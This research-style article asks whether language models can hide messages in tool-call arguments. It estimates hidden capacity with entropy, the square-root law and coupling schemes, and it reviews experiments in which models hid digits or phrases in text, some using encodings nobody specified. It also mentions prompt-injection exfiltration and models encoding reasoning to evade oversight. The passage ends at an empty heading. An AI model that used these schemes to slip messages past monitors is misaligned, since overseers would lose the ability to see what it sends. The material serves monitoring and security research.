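# Can current language models hide information in the arguments of their tool calls?

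## What a tool call carries and what it means to hide a message in one

A large language model is a program that writes text. It cannot look up today's weather, run a program or send an email on its own, so developers connect it to tools. A tool is outside software such as a search engine, a code interpreter (which runs programs the model writes) or an API (an interface through which one program requests data or an action from another). To use a tool, the model writes a structured request called a tool call. The content it fills in, such as the words of a search query, is the call's argument. A model that works through a task by making many tool calls is called an agent.

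Since the model chooses the wording of the argument, the argument could carry more than the request. Steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside content that looks ordinary, is far older than computers. Ross Anderson recounts in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* that a message under the wax of a writing tablet warned the Greeks of Xerxes' intentions. Whether a language model can hide a message in a search query depends partly on the model and partly on who handles the query along the way.

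### One call from start to finish

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* gives the example of a user asking about the weather in Paris. The developer's application sends the model the question and a description of a weather tool. The description lists the tool's arguments: a location, which is free text, and, in a fuller version of the example, the units, which must be "celsius" or "fahrenheit". The model writes a tool call, which contains the tool's name and the arguments, here Paris and celsius. The application runs the lookup and gets back 25 degrees. It then sends the model the whole exchange, including the call and the result, and the model either replies to the user or makes another call.

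Anthropic explains in *How tool use works* that the model "never runs anything on its own." Other software always runs the tool calls it writes. For most tools, that software belongs to the developer, who can inspect every argument before the call runs. But Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, where one request can set off several searches in a row, and the developer usually sees the queries only after they have been sent.

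Many parties may read an argument. The operator, the company that runs the application, can read it, and so can any monitor the operator installs, whether a person, a program or another model that checks calls for forbidden content. Users sometimes see it too. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a common standard for connecting models to tools, advises showing users the inputs before a call is sent, to guard against "malicious or accidental data exfiltration", meaning private data leaving the system. Microsoft lists the exact queries that its Copilot assistant sent to the Bing search engine, but it shows them with the finished response, after they have been sent. Model Context Protocol (2025) also advised logging tool use for audits, which would let anyone with access to the log read the argument later.

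Some tool-call arguments also reach outside parties. A search company receives the query, which the model often writes itself. In an example from OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then for "CHS-114 conference 2025", neither of which the researcher typed. OpenAI strips account and device identifiers from what it sends to Bing, which protects the user's identity but leaves the wording unchanged. When a model opens a web page, the site learns the address the model requested, and sites commonly log such addresses, as OpenAI points out in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). Models read the arguments too, because each new request contains the earlier calls. A model therefore rereads its own arguments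 at every step, and a system that passes the conversation to a second agent also passes along the arguments.

### The prisoners and the warden

The standard picture of steganography is the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons set out in 1983. Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape. The warden reads every letter between them and will put them both in solitary confinement if he sees anything in cipher, so they must hide their plan in a letter that looks innocent. He lets letters through because he hopes to fool one prisoner with a forgery. An operator has a better reason to let a model's queries through, since the model needs them to do its job.

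In a tool call, Alice is the model that writes the call, the letter is the argument (called the "cover" in this field), and the warden is the monitor. The hidden message is called the payload, and Bob is the receiver, meaning whoever reads it. Anderson makes the prisoners' task harder by assuming that the warden knows their method and lacks only their secret key. He also distinguishes a passive warden, who reads and reports messages, from an active one, who alters them before passing them on. American postal censors in the Second World War were active wardens. One of them changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?"

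Simmons had in mind a real case that closely resembles a tool-using model. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. The sensors were to report the number of missiles but nothing about their locations. Each side therefore had to work out how a sensor allowed to send some information might secretly send more.

The classical definition of successful steganography requires messages with hidden content to be statistically indistinguishable from a known collection of innocent ones. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that this is circular for the reasoning that language models write out, because somebody must already know which texts hide nothing in order to assemble the innocent collection. Tool calls seem to have the same problem, since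 operators hold vast logs of queries but don't know which ones are innocent. Laboratory studies can avoid this problem by controlling whether anything is hidden. In *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026), a monitor has to decide whether a group of agents is secretly cooperating. It sees their messages, their tool calls and the timing, but not the private prompts or inner workings of agents that other parties run. The researchers know the right answer because they put the collusion there or left it out, whereas an operator watching a deployed agent does not.

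### Hidden, scrambled and plain

Suppose a model is helping an employee whose company plans to buy a rival, and the model has instructions to keep the plan secret. If it searches for the rival's name together with "acquisition shareholder reaction", anyone who reads the query can see the leak. It might instead add a string of scrambled characters to an ordinary query. This is cryptography, which conceals what a message means. A monitor could not read the string but would see that something was there, which is what sends Alice and Bob to solitary. To use steganography, which conceals that there is a message, the model would have to write a query that reads like any other query about, say, office furniture. It would choose among several natural wordings to tell a receiver who knew the code that the purchase was going ahead.

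Much of the information that tool calls send out today is readable and even sent on purpose. OpenAI explains that if a user has told ChatGPT that she is vegan and lives in San Francisco, and later asks for restaurants nearby, ChatGPT may search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". Attackers exploit tool calls through prompt injection, which means planting instructions for the model in a web page. The instructions try to get the model to request a web address that contains the user's private data. The user may never notice, because the request can run in the background, but the data is in clear text and anyone who checked the address would find it.

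A leak is therefore steganography only if someone looked at it and missed it, not if it went unnoticed because nobody looked. This difference matters for defences. OpenAI automatically checks the searches and page visits of its Deep Research agent for information from the conversation that is about to reach a third party. When the check flags a request, the user must confirm it or the system blocks it. Such a check seems well suited to the vegan query and the poisoned address, but it is much less clear what it would find in the query about office furniture.

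### Counting in bits

The amount of information in a hidden message depends on how many different messages the sender could have sent. A choice among *n* equally likely options carries log₂ *n* bits, so two options carry one bit, four carry two, and eight carry three. The units argument in the weather tool has two permitted values, so it can carry at most one bit. A tool that accepts one of the twelve signs of the zodiac could carry log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. When choices are independent, the numbers of options multiply and the bits add, so units and sign together give 24 combinations, or about 4.6 bits.

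A choice between two values carries a full bit only if both are equally likely. People in Paris nearly always want Celsius, so a model that asked for Fahrenheit half the time would soon stand out. To avoid notice, it could send much less than a bit per call this way. The length of an argument is also a poor guide to how much it can carry. Some online shops give the model a basket code such as "bsk_a1b2c3" and require the same code in each later call. The code looks like a cipher, but it carries no information from the model because any other string would fail. Free text, by contrast, allows so many acceptable wordings that estimating its capacity, the most it could carry reliably, takes more than counting a list of options.

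Counting the possible choices also reveals channels where there seems to be no text to write. Anthropic's models cannot compose web addresses for its page-fetching tool and may open only those that have already appeared in the conversation, but Anthropic still warns in *Web fetch tool* of a "residual risk". The choice of address could be one source of such a risk. A model choosing among eight links equally worth opening can send three bits to anyone who sees which one it picks.

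### Lampson's bill

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes an early version of this problem in computer security. In its example, a customer's program gives private data to a service that someone else owns. The customer wants the result but doesn't want the owner to learn the data. The confinement problem is how to stop the service from passing the data to anyone but its caller. Leaks are hard to detect because they generally leave no evidence, whereas a service that computes wrongly at least produces wrong outputs.

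Lampson listed several ways the service could leak data to the service's owner. It could remember the data until the owner came to collect it, write it to a file, or send the owner a message. More subtly, it could encode information in the amount it bills, because the owner must get a copy of the bill. If the charge may plausibly be any whole number of cents from one cent to $10.24, there are 1,024 possible bills, so each bill carries ten bits. Lampson thought that strict rules on the form of bills could cut this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would need "more far-reaching measures".

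His measures are hard to apply to tool use. The safest rule was total isolation, under which a confined program "shall make no calls on any other program". A model with tools breaks that rule by definition. His fallback was to confine every untrusted program that the confined one calls, which nobody can impose on a public search engine. For the bill, he proposed that the customer work out the amount and the service accept or refuse it, much as in a purchase order. The equivalent for search would be for the user to write the queries, which would leave the model little to do.

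In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) applies the story to AI agents by supposing that the customer can check only whether the bill is roughly plausible, not whether it is exactly right. Her only guarantee is that the amount of information leaked cannot exceed the capacity of the channel times the number of messages, and Schroeder de Witt doubts that a low limit on bits means a low limit on harm. Anyone who reads a model's queries is in the same position. They can judge whether a query makes sense for the task, but not whether an honest model would have phrased it that way.

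The meaning of "covert channel" has changed over time. Lampson coined the term for paths that were not meant to carry information at all, such as the load a program puts on a shared machine, and he classed the bill for using the program as a "legitimate" channel. Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, uses "covert" for communication between parties who are forbidden to communicate, and "information hiding" for cases where the parties may communicate, but only about approved subjects. By that standard, a doctored search query is information hiding. The broader definition of a covert channel, any path by which information flows against the rules of a system, includes both. It suits tool calls better because a call can leak information through its timing as well as its wording.

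### Why anyone would ration an AI's output

Some proposals for safe AI depend on limiting how many bits the AI can output. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) studied the Oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. They assumed the worst case, in which the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and has at least one possible answer that would eventually lead people to release it. Their low-bandwidth Oracle may choose only from a list of answers that its designers believe to be safe. In the extreme case the list is "yes" and "no", a single bit, which seems too little to persuade anyone of anything. For more general answers, the designers would estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

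The scheme can fail when there is more than one output. Suppose the designers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits (32 possible answers) is safe, but the question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They might ask one Oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest. This is fine if someone can verify and reward the first half before the second Oracle starts. Otherwise, each Oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, because two answers that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A single Oracle could do the same over a series of questions, which is why Armstrong and O'Rourke require that it maximize only the reward for its next output.

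If such a system is given a search engine, the limit still applies to its answer, but every query is another output, written in free text and sent to readers the designers did not have in mind. A system that runs twenty searches before giving a one-bit answer has output more than one bit. Adding the tool is tempting because limited Oracles are inconvenient. *Contest*, an online call for good questions to put to an Oracle, acknowledges that users can no longer ask whatever they like or talk a question through to clarify its terms.

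### What a hidden leak requires

A model can leak information through its tool calls unnoticed only if it can encode the message, a receiver can decode it, the monitor misses it, and the model has a reason to send it. Millen described much the same requirements for older systems, where an attacker had to plant a program that would find the sensitive data, encode it and leak it slowly to a cooperating receiver, "all this without triggering alarms on audit data".

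The call still has to work, which makes it harder to encode a message in it. A query changed too much to fit the message returns useless results, and people may notice that the task is going worse.

The receiver needs both access to the argument and a shared convention for reading it. Often a party has only one of these. A search company sees every query but has no reason to know the code. Another run of the same model might well guess the code, but it sees the query only if the system passes it on. The convention need not be a secret agreed in advance. Anderson showed that if the warden only reads messages, without altering them, the sender needs just the receiver's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the receiver can decrypt. Schroeder de Witt argues that common knowledge can settle much of what is left to agree on, since two capable agents may independently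 recognise the same fact as the one worth sending.

Whether a hidden message goes unnoticed depends heavily on the monitor. A user who glances at a list of queries afterwards is a weak monitor and a program that compares thousands of calls is a stronger one, so a result against one is little evidence of what would happen against the other.

Senders have different reasons for hiding messages. Simmons's prisoners want to escape. Anwar and colleagues suggest that a language model might encode its reasoning to avoid a penalty for thinking in ways its overseers prohibit. The reason may also come from outside the model, as when an attacker plants text telling it what to send and where. In experiments, the model usually tries to hide a message because the researchers' prompt asks it to. Such experiments test capability, or what the model can do when asked, but a different experiment is needed to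 test propensity, or what it tends to do unasked.

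## How much an argument could hide in theory

A model can hide information in an argument only where it has some freedom over what to write. When all the options are equally likely, counting them measures that freedom. But an honest model usually prefers some wordings of a search query to others, and entropy, a measure from information theory, takes such preferences into account.

### The entropy ceiling

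The measure is entropy, which is the average unpredictability of a choice. An option with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits when it occurs, so a rare option carries more than a common one. Entropy is the average over all the options:

H(A | context) = Σ p(a | context) × log₂(1 / p(a | context))

Here A is the argument, and the context is everything the monitor can see that affects the choice, such as the user's request and the earlier calls. When *n* options are equally likely, the formula reduces to log₂ *n*.

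If a sender wants to leave no statistical trace, its arguments must follow the same probability distribution as an honest model's, so they have the same entropy. An argument cannot carry more information on average than its entropy, so the hidden message can average at most H(A | context) bits per call, the entropy of the argument A given the context. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (Ryabko and Ryabko, 2008) proves that a sender can get arbitrarily close to this limit when each symbol in the innocent messages depends only on a limited number of earlier ones.

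How much an argument could hide depends partly on settings that the developer controls. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the software always takes the most likely token instead, a model that isn't hiding anything will write the same argument every time it sees the same context. The argument's entropy is then zero, and any variation is a sign of hidden information.

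### Forty queries

Suppose a user wants to compare office chairs, and an honest model would be equally likely to use any of 32 phrasings for each search query. Each query could then hide log₂ 32 = 5 bits, and 40 queries could hide at most 200 bits, or 25 characters at 8 bits each, which is enough for a long password. The true figure would probably be lower, because the choices are unlikely to be independent. A model that has just searched for "best office chairs" probably won't switch to "top-rated workplace seating".

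Real phrasings are also not equally likely. The table shows what happens if one phrasing is the most likely and the other 31 share the remaining probability equally.

| Probability of the favourite | Ceiling per query | Ceiling for 40 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 32 | 5 bits | 200 bits |
| 50% | 3.5 bits | 139 bits |
| 90% | 0.96 bits | 39 bits |
| 99% | 0.13 bits | 5 bits |

With a 90% favourite, the 40 queries could still carry a ten-digit phone number, which takes about 33 bits. With a 99% favourite, they could carry one letter of the alphabet. Even that might be too much. Schroeder de Witt argues that capping capacity limits the harm from a strategic sender only if the cap is below the entropy of the most damaging fact available, which may be as simple as whether someone has a particular diagnosis.

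These ceilings apply to a sender that has to evade a statistical test. A monitor that checks only whether each query makes sense would accept all 32 phrasings, however rare, so the sender could go back to using them equally often and hide 5 bits in each query.

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured how strongly models in the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families favour one wording. It used the "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next tokens, and drew 50 outputs per prompt on tasks that included exam questions, news and stories. Alignment tuning, the later training that makes a model follow instructions and behave acceptably, divided the branching factor by two to five overall. At the start of an output the drop could be as large as tenfold, from 12 to 1.2. The entropy per token is the logarithm of the branching factor, so in that case it fell from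 about 3.6 bits to 0.26.

At 0.26 bits per token, a ten-token query could hide about 2.6 bits, and 40 such queries about 105. These estimates are only a rough guide to tool calls because Yang and colleagues didn't measure search queries, their models are old, and they left out the least likely tokens, which lowers the measured entropy somewhat. They also found that the branching factor usually falls as an output gets longer but rises again when something unexpected enters the context. A page of surprising search results might therefore raise it for the next query.

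### From a flag to a page of code

Other kinds of argument can hold more or less hidden information than a query. The counts below are illustrative, and each ceiling assumes that all the options would serve an honest model equally well.

| What the model chooses | Options | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| A yes/no flag | 2 | 1 bit |
| A start date for a news search | 30 days | 4.9 bits |
| A name for a new file | 200 sensible names | 7.6 bits |
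| A search query | 32 phrasings | 5 bits |
| A page of code | 30 separate choices between two equally good forms | 30 bits |
| The order of five lookups | 120 orders | 6.9 bits |
| The number of calls | 1 to 4 | 2 bits |

The format of an argument often allows more values than the task does. A date field accepts any day of the year, but if the user wants to fly on 3 May, the model has only one correct date to enter. Likewise, a flag accepts both true and false, but if it controls whether a file is deleted, the model has to set it correctly.

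A descriptive file name such as "Q3_sales_report" leaves little room for hidden information, but programs often give temporary files random names. If an honest model would make up eight random characters from a set of 16, the name can hide at most 32 bits, more than six of the evenly phrased queries combined. An encrypted message also looks like random characters, so the sender could use all 32 bits without making the names statistically different from honest ones.

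Code can hide information because a program can work equally well with different variable names, comments, and orderings of independent lines. Counting by tokens gives a higher figure than the table. A 400-token page at 0.26 bits per token could hide about 105 bits, as much as the 40 short queries, although this may be lower because branching factor falls over long outputs.

The order of calls can carry a message even when every argument is fixed. Ryabko and Ryabko's simplest scheme hides information in order. If a source produces two different symbols independently, *ab* is exactly as likely as *ba*, so the sender can hide one bit by choosing between them. If the two symbols are the same, they can't hide anything. An agent looking up the weather in five cities could use all 120 orders, but only if an honest agent would pick an order at random. If the user listed the cities, an honest agent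 would probably follow the list.

### What counts as leaving no trace

The definition of security behind these ceilings comes from Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*. The warden in his model has to decide which of two probability distributions produced a message: P_C, the distribution of innocent covers, or P_S, the distribution of messages with something hidden in them. Cachin measures how far apart they are by their relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

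D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(a) × log₂(P_C(a) / P_S(a))

The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and Cachin then calls the system perfectly secure. If the divergence is at most ε, the system is ε-secure.

The divergence ε limits how well any monitor can detect a dishonest sender. A monitor that never flags an honest sender must miss a dishonest one with probability at least 2^−ε. If the divergence is 0.1 bits, it misses at least 93% of the time. But divergence adds up over independent messages. After 100 calls at 0.1 bits each, the total is 10 bits, and the minimum chance of a miss falls to about one in a thousand. Cachin shows that over long runs, the best test's chance of a miss falls at essentially this exponential rate.

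Suppose that an honest model using the weather tool asks for Fahrenheit in 1% of its calls about Paris. A sender that used the two units equally often would hide one bit per call, but its calls would diverge from the honest pattern by 0.92 bits each. After ten calls, a monitor could in principle have less than a 0.2% chance of missing it. A sender that kept to the honest 1% would leave no trace but could hide only 0.08 bits per call.

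Cachin also allows for outside events that affect what people write, such as the news or the weather. Both distributions then depend on those events, so a sender has to match the honest probabilities in each situation, not just on average. Earlier messages matter in the same way. Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich show in *Provably Secure Steganography with Imperfect Sampling* that a sender who knows too little about the past can fail catastrophically. A model that wrote "color" in one query and "colour" in the next would be using two common spellings, but few honest writers alternate between them.

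The definition's usefulness depends on how realistic the assumed distribution of innocent messages, P_C, is. Cachin points out that encrypted text would be perfectly secure if innocent messages were random bits, but "no warden would allow the prisoners to use one-time pad encryption". For language models, P_C may be unknown, so Anwar and colleagues prefer to compare how useful a text is to readers who have the code and to those who don't.

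### Reaching the ceiling

*Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) works out what a perfectly secure scheme requires. The sender first encrypts the message with a key shared with the receiver, which makes the message look like random bits. The sender then needs a rule for turning those bits into text without changing the text's normal probabilities.

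Suppose an honest model phrases a query as A, B or C with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A sender hiding encrypted bits can use the next two to choose the phrasing, writing A for 00 or 01, B for 10 and C for 11. Because the bits look random, each phrasing appears as often as it would from an honest model. Someone who knows the rule learns one bit from A and two bits from B or C, for an average of 1.5 bits, which is the entropy of the choice.

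Such a rule is a coupling, a joint distribution that pairs bits with phrasings without changing the probabilities of either. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling. The minimum entropy coupling carries the most information because it adds as little randomness as possible. Most probabilities don't divide as neatly as halves and quarters, and finding the exact optimum is computationally hard, but fast approximations come within one bit of the minimum entropy.

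They tested an approximate version by hiding random 80-bit messages in text from GPT-2, an early language model, and in generated speech and images. The measured divergence was no larger than the computer's rounding error. Older methods produced divergences many orders of magnitude larger and, in these tests, generally needed more output to carry the same message. In its most efficient setting, the method took about ten times as long as running the model itself. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) also objects that the method makes occasional decoding errors and is too slow to be practical with a full vocabulary.

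Under these conditions, a monitor without the key gains nothing from knowing the model's probabilities. But the conditions require the message to arrive unaltered, and both sender and receiver to know the exact probability of every token, which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call "often unrealistic". When a language model generates the text, a program with access to the model can read the probabilities directly. The receiver has to reproduce them, so it needs the same model and the same preceding text. Another agent in the same system might have both. A search company that sees only the query doesn't have the user's conversation, and usually doesn't have the model either.

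### The square-root law

A sender that knows the honest probabilities only roughly will introduce small errors, which become easier to detect as messages accumulate. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) describes the resulting square-root law. The amount a sender can safely hide grows with the square root of the space available, so a hundred times as many messages allow only ten times as much hidden data.

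This is because chance variation grows more slowly than the number of queries. Suppose an honest model begins half its queries with "best", and a model hiding a message does so slightly more often. The honest model would use the word about 50 times in 100 queries, give or take 5, and about 5,000 times in 10,000 queries, give or take 50. With 100 times as many queries, the chance variation is only 10 times as large. If the model hiding a message keeps altering the same share of its queries, the excess grows 100 times as large and eventually stands out. To stay within the chance variation, it can alter only 10 times as many queries as before.

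In Ker's simplified theorem, a payload of size *m* is spread over *n* independent symbols. If *m* grows faster than √*n*, some detector approaches perfect accuracy, and if *m* grows more slowly, every detector eventually does little better than guessing. Cachin's measure gives the same result. A small bias δ produces a divergence proportional to δ², so *n* messages produce a total proportional to *n*δ². To keep that total constant, δ must shrink as 1/√*n*, so the payload, which is proportional to *n*δ, can grow only as √*n*.

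For such a sender, a fixed capacity in bits per call is misleading. If it could safely hide 10 bits in 40 queries, it could safely hide about 100 bits in 4,000, so its rate would drop from 0.25 bits per query to 0.025. The law also assumes that the monitor pools evidence across queries. A monitor that checked each query separately and kept no record would never notice the accumulating bias.

The law's scope is less certain. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extended it from independent symbols to sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before, but still assumed that the sender's changes are independent of each other. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) warns that the proofs rest on fairly restrictive assumptions and that other reasonable models let the payload grow in proportion to the number of messages. The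 minimum entropy coupling schemes are an example, because a sender that matches the distribution exactly introduces no bias that could accumulate across messages.

The square root law usually assumes that the detector knows the honest distribution perfectly, but an operator reading a model's queries does not. In *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010), Ker found a similar law for detectors with imperfect knowledge, so the square root limit may still apply when the operator doesn't know the exact distribution.

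### A model without help

In the coupling schemes, a separate program hides the information. It reads the model's probabilities and replaces the random draw that would normally pick each token. A model that writes a query in the ordinary way doesn't control that draw. The distribution it would have to match is its own, but it has no obvious way to read off its probabilities with the precision these schemes need.

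A model could instead write several drafts of an argument and send one that encodes the bits it wants to hide. *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* (Dedić, Itkis and colleagues, 2008) studies a sender that can only sample innocent messages, without knowing their probabilities. A key shared with the receiver assigns a label to every possible draft, and the sender keeps drafting until a label matches the hidden bits. The receiver needs only the key to read them. To hide *w* bits in one message, the sender needs about 2^*w* drafts, which means 32 drafts for 5 bits and over a million for 20. Dedić and colleagues proved that no secure and reliable method of this kind can do much better. Spreading 20 bits over 20 messages, with one bit in each, would take only about 40 drafts in all.

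Drafting also needs many alternatives. Its reliability depends on the min-entropy, *h*, which is the number of bits carried by the most likely option. The chance of a decoding error in a *w*-bit message is at most 2^(*w*−*h*). With 32 equally likely phrasings, *h* is 5, so the chance of an error is at most 1 in 16 for a one-bit message and 1 in 2 for a four-bit message. If one phrasing has a 50% probability, *h* is only 1, and the method guarantees nothing even for a one-bit message, although the entropy ceiling for that same choice was 3.5 bits.

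A model would also have to work out the label of each draft. It could use a code interpreter, but the monitor could read that tool call too. If it did the work in its written reasoning, anyone with access to the reasoning could see the rejected drafts. A simpler labeling rule would take less work but would probably be easier to detect.

Many models find it difficult to choose at random. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites experiments by West and Potts in which models without alignment tuning consistently did better than their aligned versions at tasks that require unpredictability, such as generating random numbers. The aligned models kept repeating particular answers. A model that tried to spread its queries evenly over 32 phrasings would probably overuse a few of them, and one that tried to copy the honest pattern would have to know that pattern. Training might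 teach a model a code that it can use without drafts, but unless the model also matched the honest probabilities exactly, its errors would still add up from call to call.

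## Tests that ask a model to hide a message in text

To test how well a model can hide messages unaided, researchers give it a message, a code and an ordinary question, and tell it to use the code to hide the message in its answer to the question. The main studies of this kind use written answers, not tool calls. Hiding a message in a written answer is probably easier than hiding the same message in a tool call, because an answer of several sentences has far more room than a search query and doesn't have to return useful results.

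### Counting in first letters

*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested 28 models in more than ten thousand trials. Each model had to hide a run of evenly spaced numbers, for example 1 to 8, in its answer to an everyday question, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast. A table in the prompt paired each digit with a letter, and the first letter of each sentence had to stand for the next digit. The pairing changed from trial to trial, so a model could not rely on a code it already knew. In one trial, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote eight sensible sentences about coffee whose first letters, D, M, T, P, C, R, F and B, stood for 1 to 8.

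Many models scored close to zero at every length. The table shows three of the best, and each cell covers 101 to 110 trials. The first figure in each cell is the average share of numbers the model got right, and the second is the share of answers that matched the sequence exactly.

| Digits to hide | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grok Code Fast | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% / 54% | 76% / 37% | 75% / 24% |
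| 8 | 78% / 54% | 65% / 23% | 64% / 35% |
| 16 | 29% / 0% | 36% / 4% | 24% / 0% |
| 26 | 19% / 0% | 20% / 1% | 18% / 0% |

Chance accounts for very little of this. An ordinary sentence would begin with the right letter about 6% of the time, so four sentences in a row would all do so in about one in 100,000 answers.

Opus 4.5 averaged 92% at four digits, but 46% of its answers missed an exact match. Wrong numbers cannot explain all of these failures. Four digits make at most four numbers, so one wrong number lowers an answer's score by at least 25 percentage points. With an average of 92%, at most about a third of the answers could have contained a wrong number. The other failed answers must have had every number right, and they probably failed because they had an extra sentence, since Karpov's error analysis has a separate category for answers with the right letters but the wrong number of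 sentences. A receiver who knew how many digits to expect could easily read such an answer.

Opus 4.5 also seems to have got about the same number of digits right at every length, even though its percentage score fell as the sequences grew longer. It got 78% of an 8-digit sequence right, 46% of a 10-digit one, 29% at 16 digits, 19% at 26 and 12% at 50, which works out to about five or six digits each time. Perhaps it stopped writing or lost its place after that.

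### From digits to bits

Eight freely chosen digits could carry 26.6 bits, at log₂ 10 (about 3.3 bits) per digit. The messages in this test carried less because their numbers had to be evenly spaced. Only about 1,300 rising sequences of this kind take exactly eight digits to write, so choosing one carries about 10 bits. The code would work just as well for a phone number, which follows no such pattern, but the test doesn't show whether the models could use it for one.

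Even 26.6 bits is not much for the amount of text. The coffee answer is 108 words long, so it hides about a quarter of a bit per word. At that density, a ten-word search query would hide 2.5 bits. The code also uses one sentence per digit, and a query is rarely more than one sentence, so each query would hold one digit. The model would need eight queries in the right order to send what Opus 4.5 could fit into one answer about half the time.

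An earlier paper by the same researcher and three colleagues, *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* (2025), tested both prompted and fine-tuned models (fine-tuning is further training on examples). According to Karpov, the models passed messages of up to 32 bits, but only when sender and receiver had coordinated beforehand. The newer test also assumes coordination, since whoever reads the answer needs the table of letters. The payload hardly grew between the two papers, but they used different tests, so the figures don't show a trend.

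Results on the newer test show more signs of progress. Average accuracy across all lengths rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 45% for Opus 4.1 and 55% for Opus 4.5. In Anthropic's smaller Haiku series, it rose from 9% for version 3 to 20% for version 4.5.

### Hiding the working as well as the message

Sending a message that the prompt supplies is a different skill from working something out in secret. Karpov tested the second skill with five models: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1. The models had to answer an ordinary question while secretly solving a maths problem, spelling out the working in the first letters of their words. All 83 attempts failed. Some answers didn't use the code, some attempted it but got the problem wrong, and some appeared to contain a message but didn't. GPT-5.2 gave two correct solutions, but the hidden text hadn't helped, and the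 model had apparently solved the problems internally.

Eighty-three attempts is a small sample for a claim about what models cannot do. A model that succeeds 3.5% of the time would still fail all 83 about one time in twenty, and these attempts were split among five models. The test did not include Claude Opus 4.5 or Grok Code Fast, which did best on the counting test. It also used a much denser code than the counting test, with a letter in every word rather than a digit in every sentence.

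However, a larger study cited by Karpov, *All Code, No Thought* (2025), supports the same conclusion. Guo, Sleight and Roger tested ten models on reasoning in 28 ciphers, and the models lost accuracy in all but trivial ciphers. This task should be easier than steganography, because enciphered text doesn't have to look ordinary.

These failures are less reassuring for tool calls than they seem, because a model that leaks a client's name through a query already has the name in its context and only needs to encode it. A code as simple as the one in the counting test doesn't require encoded reasoning, though such reasoning would help with more demanding schemes, such as choosing among many drafts of a query.

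### When the receiver misses the message

Most studies count a transmission as a success if the receiver returns the original message. When it doesn't, the sender may have failed to encode the message or the receiver may have failed to read it. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, examined the two steps separately. They had three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, hide a short phrase, such as "serene lakes", in answers to ordinary requests. Each model produced 400 answers with each of six codes, for 7,200 in all. A second copy of the same model, which was given the code but not the phrase, tried to recover the phrase from each answer. Separately, a program that was given the phrase checked whether the phrase could be reconstructed from the text.

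The receivers recovered 4,821 phrases, about two-thirds of the total. Among the failures, the program found 168 answers, about 7%, that did contain the phrase. Judging senders by what receivers recover therefore did not miss much successful encoding here. But 168 is a minimum, because the program could recognise only the forms its designers had thought of.

The binary code turns each letter into eight ones and zeros. The first version of the program searched for literal strings of ones and zeros and found none in Gemini's 400 answers, but the second copy of Gemini had recovered the phrase from 331 of them. The researchers looked at the answers and found that Gemini had encoded the digits in ways the instructions had not mentioned. In some answers, words with an even number of letters stood for zero and words with an odd number for one. In others, the digit depended on which half of the alphabet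 a word's first letter came from.

The researchers added six new ways of reading the texts, and the program then found the phrase in 706 more answers, 675 of them Gemini's. Gemini's rate of confirmed encodings rose from 43% to 71%, which moved it from last place to first, though the answers were the same. Tailor and colleagues caution that a successful reconstruction doesn't prove the model meant to encode the phrase that way. Coincidence is unlikely, however, because they got no matches when they used the new methods to check 1,500 answers for the wrong phrases.

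The two copies of Gemini had the same incomplete instructions, which named the code but did not say how to work it into the words. The receiver usually decoded the messages anyway. It read 157 of 158 messages hidden in word lengths, while GPT-5.4-mini read 19 of them and Claude Haiku 4.5 read one. This suggests that two copies of a model can sometimes fill in the missing part of a convention without discussing it, although the receiver may have tried several readings until one made sense. The results also mean that a monitor built on a different model could be given the code's name and still miss the message.

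GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku struggled mainly with extracting the symbols from the text. The researchers gave both models 72 of Gemini's answers and told them exactly which features to look at. GPT-5.4-mini extracted the right symbols from 29 and Haiku from 31. Neither got the word lengths right in any of 12 texts. When the researchers supplied the correct symbols, GPT-5.4-mini reconstructed all 72 messages and Haiku reconstructed 56. A short program can easily count letters, which is hard for a language model, so a person with a script and access to a log of queries could read messages that these receivers missed. A test in which both sender and receiver are models can therefore understate how much information gets out.

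### When the receiver corrects the message

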